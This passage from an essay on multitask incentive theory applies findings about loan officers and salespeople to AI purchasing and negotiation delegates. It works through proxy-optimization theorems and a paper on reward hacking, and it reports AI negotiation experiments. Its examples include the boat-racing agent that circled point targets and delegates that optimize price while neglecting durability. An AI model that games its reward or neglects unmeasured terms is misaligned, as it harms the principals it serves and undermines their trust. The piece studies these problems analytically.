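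The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, and the new plan applied to every officer on one of them. This assignment was not random, but in 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans, so Agarwal and Ben-David could compare how each group changed between the two years. Their data covered more than 30,000 applications handled by more than 130 officers.

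| Outcome | Effect of volume pay |
|---|---|
| Applications received | No detectable change |
| Number of loans made | 31% higher |
| Average size of a loan | 15% higher |
| Loans approved for more than the applicant asked | 17.4%, against about 3.5% under fixed pay |
| Time to a decision | About 3 days shorter, from about 40 |
| Credit scores of approved borrowers | No detectable change |
| Interest rates, for similar borrowers | No detectable change |
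| Borrowers 90 days late within a year | 1.2 percentage points higher, from 4.3% |

The officers lent more to the people who were already applying, which was what the formula rewarded but not what the bank had hoped for. The last row works out to a 28% rise in defaults, though the paper's abstract gives 24%.

Defaults rose although the approved borrowers looked as good on paper as before. Agarwal and Ben-David explain this by distinguishing *hard information*, such as a credit score, from *soft information*, such as the impression an officer forms in a long interview with a business owner. Soft information enters the bank's files mainly through the officer's risk rating. Under volume pay, the weight of outside credit scores in approval decisions nearly doubled, while the weight of the officers' own ratings fell by two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Officers seem to have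 stopped acting on their doubts. This is an inference, because nobody can observe soft information directly, but it accounts for several of the results.

The larger loans also made defaults harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David built a statistical model of default from the 2004 loans and applied it to those of 2005. It still worked for officers on a fixed salary, but for officers on the bonus, its predictions bore no relation to who defaulted. The failure was concentrated in loans that exceeded the applicant's request. The bank had made few such loans before, so its past records were a poor guide to them. In the first draft of their paper, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David also found that loans made at the end of a month were more often bad, which resembles the rush among the software salespeople.

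The bank had tried to protect loan quality. An officer lost the bonus if reviewers found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5% of the loans the officer had approved. A committee that included the branch manager also had to approve each loan, and the manager's career depended on sound lending. Neither safeguard prevented the rise in defaults, probably because reviewers and managers relied on the loan files, which looked fine.

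The study is limited to one bank and one year, during a credit boom, and the officers knew they were in a pilot. Agarwal and Ben-David found no sign that the effect faded over the twelve months. They don't calculate whether the bank lost money overall, and 31% more loans at a default rate of about 5.5% could in principle have been profitable. But the bank's risk managers, who checked the results every month, reported at the beginning of 2006 that defaults were higher than expected and recommended ending the plan. The bank then put everyone back on a fixed salary.

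### What inspection can catch

Whether inspecting the neglected work fixes the problem seems to depend on what the inspector checks. At the bank, checking the paperwork did not help, but counting defaults exposed the problem within about a year. That delay matters less for a bank that makes thousands of similar loans than for a firm that signs one maintenance contract every five years.

Another response is to replace judgment with hard information, meaning facts the bank can record. *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines a lender that did this. The lender paid its loan officers for volume and passed any application whose score, based only on hard information, cleared a cut-off. When an application failed, officers increasingly re-entered it with different figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. Extra measurement protects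 quality only to the extent that the agent cannot manipulate the new measure.

### From effort to the terms of a deal

In the factory and school results, how much quality suffers depends on how strongly the tasks compete for a person's time and energy. There is no reason to expect a loss of similar size with software that bargains.

The salespeople and loan officers could also raise the measured result with almost no effort by giving the counterparty something the formula counted little or not at all. A customer was happy to sign early for a lower price, and a business owner could accept a larger loan than he had asked for. The pump-seal seller likewise accepted a lower price in return for supplying a lower grade. The seller's cost of durability determines how large a price cut the buyer's delegate can get for each grade it gives up, and the trade doesn't require anyone to be tired or short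 of time.

Both mechanisms operated at the bank. An officer saves effort by ignoring a bad impression of an applicant or never forming one, while approving a larger sum changes only the terms of the loan. Agarwal and Ben-David found that new borrowers and larger loans each contributed to the rise in defaults, so the part that involved only terms was not trivial. That part is also the most relevant to a delegate that can read another document with almost no effort.

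The direction of these effects is a better guide than their size. The 6% to 8% loss depended on a steep commission plan and on salespeople who could discount freely, and the rise in defaults depended on loan officers with wide discretion over whom to lend to and how much. A delegate that can only choose from a short menu of approved trade-offs can concede less. The people in these studies were also selling software or making loans, and Larkin's salespeople sacrificed price. A purchasing delegate scored on price, by contrast, would protect it and make concessions on terms such as durability or service, where losses take longer to show than a discount on an invoice.

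## Why would the result apply to an AI that earns no wage?

The teachers, salespeople and loan officers in these studies all cared about their pay, and most people prefer an easier day. An AI delegate earns nothing, doesn't tire and has no household budget to protect. Holmström and Milgrom derived their results from people's dislike of extra effort and risk, so it is fair to doubt that the results apply to software.

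The two-task formula itself supports the doubt. If the delegate doesn't mind risk, *r* is zero, and if work on one term doesn't make work on the other more tiring, C₁₂ is zero too. The formula then reduces to α₁ = B₁, so the principal should reward a lower price at its full value and has no reason to weaken the incentive. The table compares each part of the model with its nearest AI counterpart.

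| Part of the model | For a human agent | For an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, B | The value of the work to the principal | The same |
| Incentive strength, α | Extra pay per unit of measured result | The weight on the measured term in the instruction, score or training reward |
| Salary, β | What makes the job worth taking | None |
| Effort, t | Hours and attention | Computation, and the choice of which terms to press or concede |
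| Cost of effort, C | Tiredness, boredom, lost time | The operator's computing bill, usually small |
| Dislike of risk, r | The discount for an uncertain wage | None, unless someone writes it into the objective |
| Noise, σ² | Luck, which makes pay risky | Errors in the score, which make training less accurate |
| Unpaid effort, t̄ | Work the agent does willingly | Any concern for unmeasured terms that the model brings from training |

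For an AI negotiator, the salary and the dislike of risk drop out of the model, so the principal doesn't have to pay the agent for bearing wage risk. The cost of effort almost drops out too. If that cost were the only reason that improving one term of a deal could come at the expense of another, the multitask problem would disappear with it.

Unlike the software, the company that runs a delegate has income and costs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that receives a share of the value of its results and pays for its own computation. The principal sees the quality of the result but not which language model the agent used or how much text it generated. If τ is the smallest share at which using a given model is worthwhile for the agent, the principal's best share for that model is √τ, so a τ of 4% gives a best share of 20%. If its share is too low,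 the agent may secretly switch to a cheaper model. But quality here is a single number, so this shirking doesn't involve neglecting one task in favor of another.

### The seller's costs link the terms

In a negotiation, the terms compete because of what they cost the other side. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher has to choose between drilling and discussion because the teacher's energy is limited. Even if discussing both price and grade takes the pump-seal delegate no effort, it still has to choose between a low price and a high grade because a higher grade costs the seller more to produce.

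*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) offers a precedent for replacing the agent's costs with a limit on which results can occur together. It studies AI outputs whose dimensions depend on one another, and likens this dependence to the cost links in the multitask model.

The pump seals show how the link works. A seal of grade *q* is worth 20 + 8*q* to the buyer, and its price is 11 + 2*q*². Suppose the delegate's objective counts only a share *w* of the value of durability. With *w* = 0 it counts nothing but the price, and with *w* = 1 it counts everything the buyer does. Leaving out the constant 20, which doesn't affect the choice, the delegate maximizes

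8*wq* − (11 + 2*q*²)

A small increase in grade adds to the score at a rate of 8*w* and to the price at a rate of 4*q*. The delegate stops where the two rates are equal, so it agrees to grade *q* = 2*w*. Putting this grade into the buyer's net gain, 9 + 8*q* − 2*q*², gives

buyer's net gain = 9 + 16*w* − 8*w*²

| Share of quality counted, *w* | Grade agreed | Price | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
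| 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 11.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 15.50 | 16.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 29 | 15 |

This calculation doesn't include the delegate's effort, pay or attitude to risk. The buyer loses 8(1 − *w*)² compared with the best deal, so the first increases in *w* reduce the loss the most. A delegate that counts half of quality's value, rather than none of it, removes three quarters of the loss. Counting too much also hurts the buyer, who loses as much at *w* = 1.5 as at *w* = 0.5.

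Incentive strength also means something different here, because only the relative weights matter. Multiplying the whole objective by ten leaves the agreed grade the same, since the delegate doesn't weigh the reward against any effort of its own. Doubling the weight on price while leaving the weight on quality alone has the same effect as halving *w*. If the objective contains only the price, any positive weight on it, however small, leads to grade 0. Similarly, a bonus of one cent an hour was enough to end all the home contractor's effort on care.

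The size of the reward matters again if something stops the delegate from always choosing the deal with the highest score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) includes such a restraint, entropy regularization, which keeps some variety in a system's responses. Under that restraint, behavior shifts gradually as the reward grows, so the restraint partly fills the role of the cost of effort in the human model.

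The seller's costs don't always link a lower price to lower durability. A better production process may both cut waste and make the seals last longer. Durability and a low price are then complements, and pressing on price may not harm durability. The derivation also assumes that the delegate and the seller can agree on a grade and that the seller will deliver it. If nobody can check the grade, a seller who cares only about this sale will ship grade 0 whatever the delegate's objective.

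### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A principal could avoid the loss by setting *w* to 1. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why that is hard by comparing an AI system's reward function with a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation and align the agent perfectly with the principal. Real contracts are far less complete. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

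AI rewards have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. People can't foresee every situation when they draft a contract or design a reward, and covering more situations takes time and money. Contracts leave out things a court couldn't verify, and rewards leave out things nobody knows how to teach a machine. Contracting parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as developers plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

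Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also address the objection about wages. They call it a "seemingly critical difference" that human agents have their own interests, whereas an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle. They answer that the system acts on the reward its designer actually wrote, so any difference between that reward and what the designer wanted has the same effect as a conflict of interest. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game had no stake in pay or effort, but it learned to circle around the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

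Holmström and Milgrom remark that an agent who shares the principal's objective needs no bonus, and the same is true of an AI delegate. The delegate's objective comes from its instructions and training, and the incentive problem exists to the extent that this objective differs from B. The contract analogy explains why a difference is likely but does not estimate its size. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework.

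*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. *Risk* comes from noise in the measure. *Distortion* is the extent to which actions that raise the measure differ from actions that create value. Using an AI delegate removes the need to pay anyone for bearing risk but leaves distortion unchanged. The price of a pump seal has no noise, since it is printed on the invoice, but it can be badly distorted because it falls whether the seller accepts a smaller margin or supplies a less durable seal.

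People often call this kind of distortion *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, which is that a statistical regularity in past data tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. Suppose the firm had always bought grade 2 seals, from sellers with different margins. In its records, each unit off the price would have added a unit to the buyer's net gain, and a manager might reasonably conclude that price was all a delegate needed to know. But once margins are at their minimum, the delegate lowers the price from 19 to 11 and the buyer's net gain falls by 8. The bank's model of default failed in a similar way after the bank began paying its officers for volume.

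How far the regularity breaks down depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a result that selecting more strictly for high proxy scores first becomes useless and then harmful as large gaps become more common relative to large differences in real value. A delegate that asks a thousand suppliers for quotes faces this problem, because the lowest quote may come from an unusually efficient firm or from one that has cut an unusual number of corners, and the delegate can't tell which from the price.

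### What happens to the attributes a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the contract analogy as a theorem. It describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, raising one past some point means lowering another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The machine has no salary and no cost of effort, so only the limit on resources links the attributes, much as the seller's costs link price and durability.

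The first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state, as seal grade is when a delegate buys grade 0 seals. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. The score would then go up, so the original state couldn't have been final.

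An omitted attribute at its floor may be tolerable, or even the best outcome. The second theorem therefore adds two conditions under which the person's losses can become arbitrarily large. The first, technically called *compactness*, is that any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they put only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started.

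The condition about floors matters a great deal in commercial deals. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why with two attributes, *x* and *y*, whose sum is the true value. Both have a floor of zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. A machine that maximizes only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of 4.25, while the best possible total is about 6.64. If both attributes started at 3, the machine reduces the total from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though *y* falls to zero.

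The pump-seal buyer could also end up ahead. Suppose the firm had been buying grade 2 seals from a seller with a margin of *m*, for a net gain of 18 − *m*. A delegate that optimizes only price cuts both the margin and the grade, leaving the buyer a net gain of 9. If the old margin was 1, the buyer loses 8. If it was more than 9, the buyer is better off, although still worse off than with a delegate that also counted durability. The loss is limited because a grade 0 seal still works for a while. If a failed seal could release something toxic, the loss could be much larger. A buyer can also reduce the loss by refusing anything below grade 1, in which case the same delegate leaves a net gain of 15.

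Neth also objects to the compactness condition because it rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can clearly fail in such cases. He builds a better account on the simpler idea that the best feasible state doesn't have every omitted attribute at its minimum. The pump seals pass that test because the best grade is 2. Standard road salt probably fails it, since the buyer wants nothing beyond the minimum specification, and a delegate that looks only at price does no harm there.

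Including every attribute doesn't remove the problem if the weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with everything a person values but trade one thing off against another at different rates than the person would. Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some choice of weights, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. The pump-seal delegate with *w* = 0.5 makes a milder version of this mistake, as did the software salespeople who lost only 20 cents of commission for each dollar of discount. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful weights exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. More encouragingly, they find that such a proxy always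 leads to a state in which no attribute could improve without another getting worse.

These theorems assume a machine that optimizes very well, and a less capable one may do less damage. If a delegate picked one of the four whole grades at random, at the going price, the buyer would gain 14 on average, compared with 9 from the perfect price minimizer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a much more general result for systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Their result concerns catastrophes, however, and they note that most documented cases of machines exploiting their rewards have been benign. A box of short-lived seals is benign in the same sense. A random delegate would also be useless against a seller with a large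 margin, because the buyer would then benefit from skill at lowering the price.

### A fixed budget of effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model directly to AI. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the principal wanted. In the paper's model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Each additional unit of effort on a dimension improves it less than the one before.

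Let *vᵢ* be the value of dimension *i* to the principal and *rᵢ* its weight in the evaluation. The agent acts as if it were maximizing quality with these *effective weights*:

- λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*vᵢ* for a dimension the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)*vᵢ* for a dimension it doesn't cover

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's real goal, drives the agent's behavior. The *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by *vᵢ*. For every uncovered dimension it equals 1 − λ, the lowest value in the model. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered dimensions therefore get too little effort.

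In a simple example, two dimensions are each worth 1 per unit to the principal, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers one dimension with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension. An even split would be best, and the principal loses about 5% of the achievable value. If the reward on price matches its true value, the *w* in the pump-seal example equals 1 − λ.

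Wang and Huang present the result as following from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, but it also depends on the effective weights, which they introduce as a separate assumption about behavior. The result depends almost entirely on λ being greater than zero, because at λ = 0 the agent cares about every dimension exactly as the principal does and the distortion disappears. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation, but they don't do it. The model therefore shows what follows if evaluation pulls an agent away from its principal's goal, but not whether or how strongly it does.

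The main proof also has a small gap. Wang and Huang claim that uncovered dimensions get strictly less effort than is ideal whenever every dimension gets some, but they prove this only when effort is equally productive in all dimensions. The general claim is still true. If an uncovered dimension kept its ideal share of effort, no other dimension could get less than its own ideal share, and the covered ones would get more, so the total would exceed the budget.

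A bigger problem is the claim that the distortion index shows which covered dimensions get too much effort. According to the paper, a covered dimension gets too much effort if its reward weight exceeds its true value, and too little if the weight is below it. But effort depends on how a weight compares with the others. If the reward weight in the two-dimensional example falls from 1 to 0.5, the paper's rule predicts too little effort on the covered dimension. The agent instead gives it 69% of its effort, well above half, because the uncovered dimension has an even lower effective weight. A firm using the index to check a delegate would have to compare the terms with one another rather than with a fixed threshold of 1.

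Wang and Huang claim that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. A negotiating delegate might have access to email, a supplier database and an ordering system. Each tool adds at least one new dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who can evaluate five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them in the smaller system and 10% in the larger one. As long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls toward zero.

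The arithmetic is right if one accepts the way of counting, but falling coverage doesn't have to mean growing harm. Wang and Huang infer growing harm from a result they haven't proved, and their own model contains counterexamples. With the square roots, equal values, a reward weight of 1 and λ = 0.5 all held fixed, the principal loses 5.1% of the achievable value when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 5.7% when it covers a third, and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. When almost nothing is covered, the agent underweights nearly all dimensions equally, so their relative weights hardly change. The loss can grow if developers put more and more reward on the few dimensions they still measure, which could well happen, but that is an additional assumption.

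The pump seal example suggests that a single overall score can be enough to evaluate the whole job. The buyer's net gain is one number, and a delegate that maximizes it chooses the right grade. The paper also dismisses overall scores, arguing that one number carries too little information about many dimensions, but the difficulty is finding a number that weighs everything correctly.

Wang and Huang report no experiments and list empirical tests as future work. One useful test they propose is to give the same model more tools and see whether quality falls on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. The fixed budget may also matter less in bargaining than in other jobs. A delegate with limited computation might skim a warranty while it works on the price. More computation would fix that, but it wouldn't make durable seals cheaper to produce.

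### Could the delegate work out what the principal wants?

In all of these models, the principal's concern for quality reaches the delegate only in part. People constantly fill such gaps. For example, any sensible supplier understands that an order for peas doesn't permit rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work as well as they do because law and culture supply *implied terms*, which the parties never wrote down. In 2018 they proposed a research agenda for building AI that could fill gaps in the same way.

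Today's language models have a head start on that agenda because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many complaints about parts that wore out early. A delegate built on one may ask about durability even if its instructions mention only price. In the pump-seal model, *w* is then above zero even though no one set it. Even a delegate that infers only half the value of durability recovers 6 of the 8 that the buyer would otherwise lose. This inferred concern is the closest thing an AI delegate has to the unpaid effort in Holmström and Milgrom's model, and the case for muting an incentive depends on it, just as it depends on the contractor's willingness to take care.

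Knowing that buyers care about durability is not enough to infer how much this buyer does. The 8 per grade depends on what it costs the firm to stop a pump and replace a seal, which appears in no public text. Training that rewards price alone over thousands of practice negotiations may also teach the model to trade quality away, even if it can still identify quality as important. Experiments are needed to establish how well delegates infer unstated preferences in practice.

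A delegate can also be wrong to infer that the buyer cares about durability. "Get the lowest price" usually means the lowest price for a seal that will do the job, but sometimes the buyer means it literally. For example, a firm that plans to scrap a pump next month doesn't need a durable seal. If its delegate assumed otherwise and bought grade 2, the firm would pay 19 when a seal costing 11 would have been enough.

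## What do experiments with AI negotiators show about unmeasured terms?

An AI delegate can get its principal a bad deal even when nobody has told it to put too much weight on price. It may bargain badly, or it may not know what the principal wants. In the pump-seal example, any of these three problems can cost the buyer the same amount.

| Delegate | Grade bought | Price | Worth to buyer | Buyer's net gain |
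|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the buyer fully | 2 | 19 | 36 | 17 |
| Counts only the price | 0 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Bargains badly | 2 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| Overestimates the value of durability | 4 | 43 | 52 | 9 |

The bad bargainer picks the right seal but lets the seller's margin grow from 1 to 9. The delegate that overestimates durability values each grade at 16 instead of 8, so it keeps paying for higher grades until it reaches grade 4.

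The multitask model describes the delegate scored only on price. Economists call this delegate's failure *crowding out*, because pressure on a measured term makes an unmeasured one worse. A more capable AI model would fix the bad bargaining, and better information would fix the overestimate, but neither would help a delegate whose score leaves out durability. A firm with a disappointing delegate therefore needs to know which problem it has.

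### What a weaker negotiator costs

Some of the best evidence on bad bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend, traded their belongings through AI delegates. Anthropic's Claude model first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should bargain. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

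Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, determined who got what, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey.

Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different models got for them. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These amounts are large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

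Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, but those averages cover different goods. When Anthropic compared comparable sales, changing the buyer's model changed the price by only $2.45. Anthropic acknowledges that even this estimate may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

The people with the weaker delegate seemed not to notice. In the survey, participants saw their purchases and sales from all four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. The ranking is weak evidence, because a sample of 28 would usually miss a modest preference for Opus. People may also have cared more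 about which items they got than about a few dollars. Still, price is the easiest term of a deal to check, so a principal who overlooks a poor price will probably find it even harder to notice a seal that wears out early.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined cruder mistakes by having nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate in simulated sales. The buyer's delegate received the retail price and instructions to get the lowest possible price within a budget. The seller's delegate received both the retail and wholesale prices, with instructions not to sell below wholesale. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. At the lowest budget, the delegates should have made no deal, since any sale would break the buyer's limit or the seller's.

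Some buyers nevertheless exceeded their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale price. Other buyers paid more than the retail price, which a generous budget allows. For example, a delegate with a $1,200 budget that pays $1,100 for a laptop that retails for $1,000 stays within its limit but wastes at least $100. These are failures of competence, because a delegate that overpays does badly on its own score and gets its principal nothing better in return.

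Within one family of models, the larger versions bargained better as both buyers and sellers. But Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest of the nine models, was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. A purchasing firm might therefore gain less by upgrading its own model than it loses when its suppliers upgrade theirs. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

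Liang and Xu used a stricter test, comparing their delegates with ideal play. In their 9,840 negotiations, the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods would be, but the seller had to infer it from the buyer's offers. The benchmark was a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and correctly updates those beliefs as offers arrive. The delegates agreed on a contract 98.9% of the time and, leaving delay aside, captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. But they needed an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark, and each round of delay made a deal worth less. If each round of delay cut the remaining value by a tenth, a deal in round three would keep only 81% of its round-one value. In the experiment, delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

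The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Several of the models Zhu and colleagues tested are much older, so the blunders they describe may already be rare among the best current models.

But a more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. Project Deal used models from a single company, while Liang and Xu matched the strongest models from different companies. In their matches, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the joint gain as a seller, although it was highly capable by other measures. Google's Gemini got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A firm that wants a good bargainer would have to test a model in the role it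 will play, against the kinds of models its suppliers are likely to use.

All of these gaps are in money. The broken bike in Project Deal was in the same condition at $38 and at $65, so the extra $27 that Opus got came entirely from the buyer. The results show how much skill is worth when only the price is left to settle, but not what a skilled delegate would do if it could get a lower price by accepting a worse bike.

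### What the delegate doesn't know

A delegate also needs accurate information about what its principal wants. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They talked with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and a delegate then traded on their behalf. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the delegate's information matched their taste.

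The delegate's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical delegate ordered about 27 correctly. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but concluded that the market fell short mostly because the delegates lacked information about people, and less because of how they traded.

In Project Deal, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste almost perfectly but didn't know he had no use for a second one. The short interview had not covered this, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Changing how much weight the delegate gave to price would not have provided the missing information.

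The 61% probably doesn't apply to business purchases. Taste in books is hard to describe, whereas a firm can calculate what a pump failure costs and put the figure in the prompt. But a person who likes detective novels will usually say so when asked about books, while a purchasing manager may not think to mention that the supplier's technician comes out on Sundays.

Missing information and crowding out should leave different patterns of error. Suppose a delegate tries to serve the buyer fully but doesn't know whether a grade of durability is worth 4 or 12, and thinks both are equally likely. The average is 8, so it buys grade 2, the same grade it would buy if it knew the true value. A delegate with a wrong estimate may buy too high or too low a grade, while pressure on price pushes only toward lower grades. If a firm's delegates sometimes buy better seals than it needs, a lack of information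 is a more likely cause than a price-only score.

Liang and Xu similarly isolated bad bargaining by writing prompts that gave the delegates the facts they needed, including the probabilities of high and low demand. A contract that lost money therefore resulted from an error in reasoning or bargaining.

### Do instructions to bargain hard change the result?

Pressure on price can crowd out other terms only if it changes how a delegate bargains. Project Deal offers some evidence on this because participants chose their delegate's style. One man worried that his colleagues would think of him as a haggler and asked his delegate to be nice. Another told his delegate to bargain hard and open with a low offer. Claude later read all the interviews and marked which people had asked for aggressive bargaining.

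Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference well within the range of chance. The aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold. The delegates could follow instructions about style, though. When one person asked for a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the delegate stayed in character throughout.

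These results don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The p-value for buyers, 0.778, implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did, and the experiment might not have detected it. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough delegate may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their delegates performed.

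For Project Swap, Anthropic varied the instructions itself, re-running every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, though the instructions may still have had some effect.

Liang and Xu found that one kind of instruction, the number that sets the cost of delay, had a very large effect. This number changes which offers are worth accepting, while a request for toughness may change only the delegate's manner. The other side's delegate also had the number, so it may have conceded more to an opponent it predicted would wait. The effect may therefore be smaller when a firm gives its delegate the number in private.

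A principal can also weaken the pressure on price by accident, by giving the delegate a large budget. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer's delegate to get the lowest possible price, but delegates with larger budgets gave in sooner and got significantly smaller discounts on the same products. The budget seems to have worked partly as a target, although it was only meant to stop the delegate from overspending.

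None of these experiments directly tests what happens when the weight on price changes relative to everything else. A delegate that counts only the price already buys grade 0, so telling it to try harder changes nothing. The weak effect of aggressive instructions could therefore mean that there is no crowding out, or that the delegate has already given up everything it can.

### Warmth, dominance and the other side's impression

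The MIT competition measured something close to goodwill. In its enlarged version, 278 people wrote prompts for AI delegates, which carried out 180,098 negotiations. Each delegate met every other delegate twice in each exercise. One exercise was the sale of a chair, where the two sides negotiated only the price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The others were a rental contract and an employment contract, each with several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant might accept a longer lease in return for a parking space.

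After each negotiation, Vaccaro and colleagues measured its *subjective value* for the other side, meaning the impression it had left on them. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu set out this idea in 2006, and Curhan is one of the competition's organisers. In their questionnaire, the *Subjective Value Inventory*, negotiators rate how they feel about the outcome, themselves, the process, and their relationship with the other side. A supplier who got a decent price but felt bullied would rate the outcome well and the relationship badly.

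In the competition, AI systems supplied the ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues compared simulated ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.576, so the simulated ratings account for about a third (0.576²) of the variation in the human ones. They are good enough to compare large groups of delegates, but they predict poorly how one supplier's sales manager will feel after one negotiation.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and, separately, on dominance, so a prompt could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests.

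Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warm delegates earned more points than cold ones in the contracts with several issues, claimed more value in the price negotiations, created more joint value and left a better impression. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm delegates earned fewer points than cold ones and did not create significantly more joint value. Their overall advantage came from reaching a deal more often. In a hypothetical example, a warm delegate that closes 90% of its negotiations at 50 points each averages 45 points overall, while a cold one that closes 70% at 60 points each averages 42.

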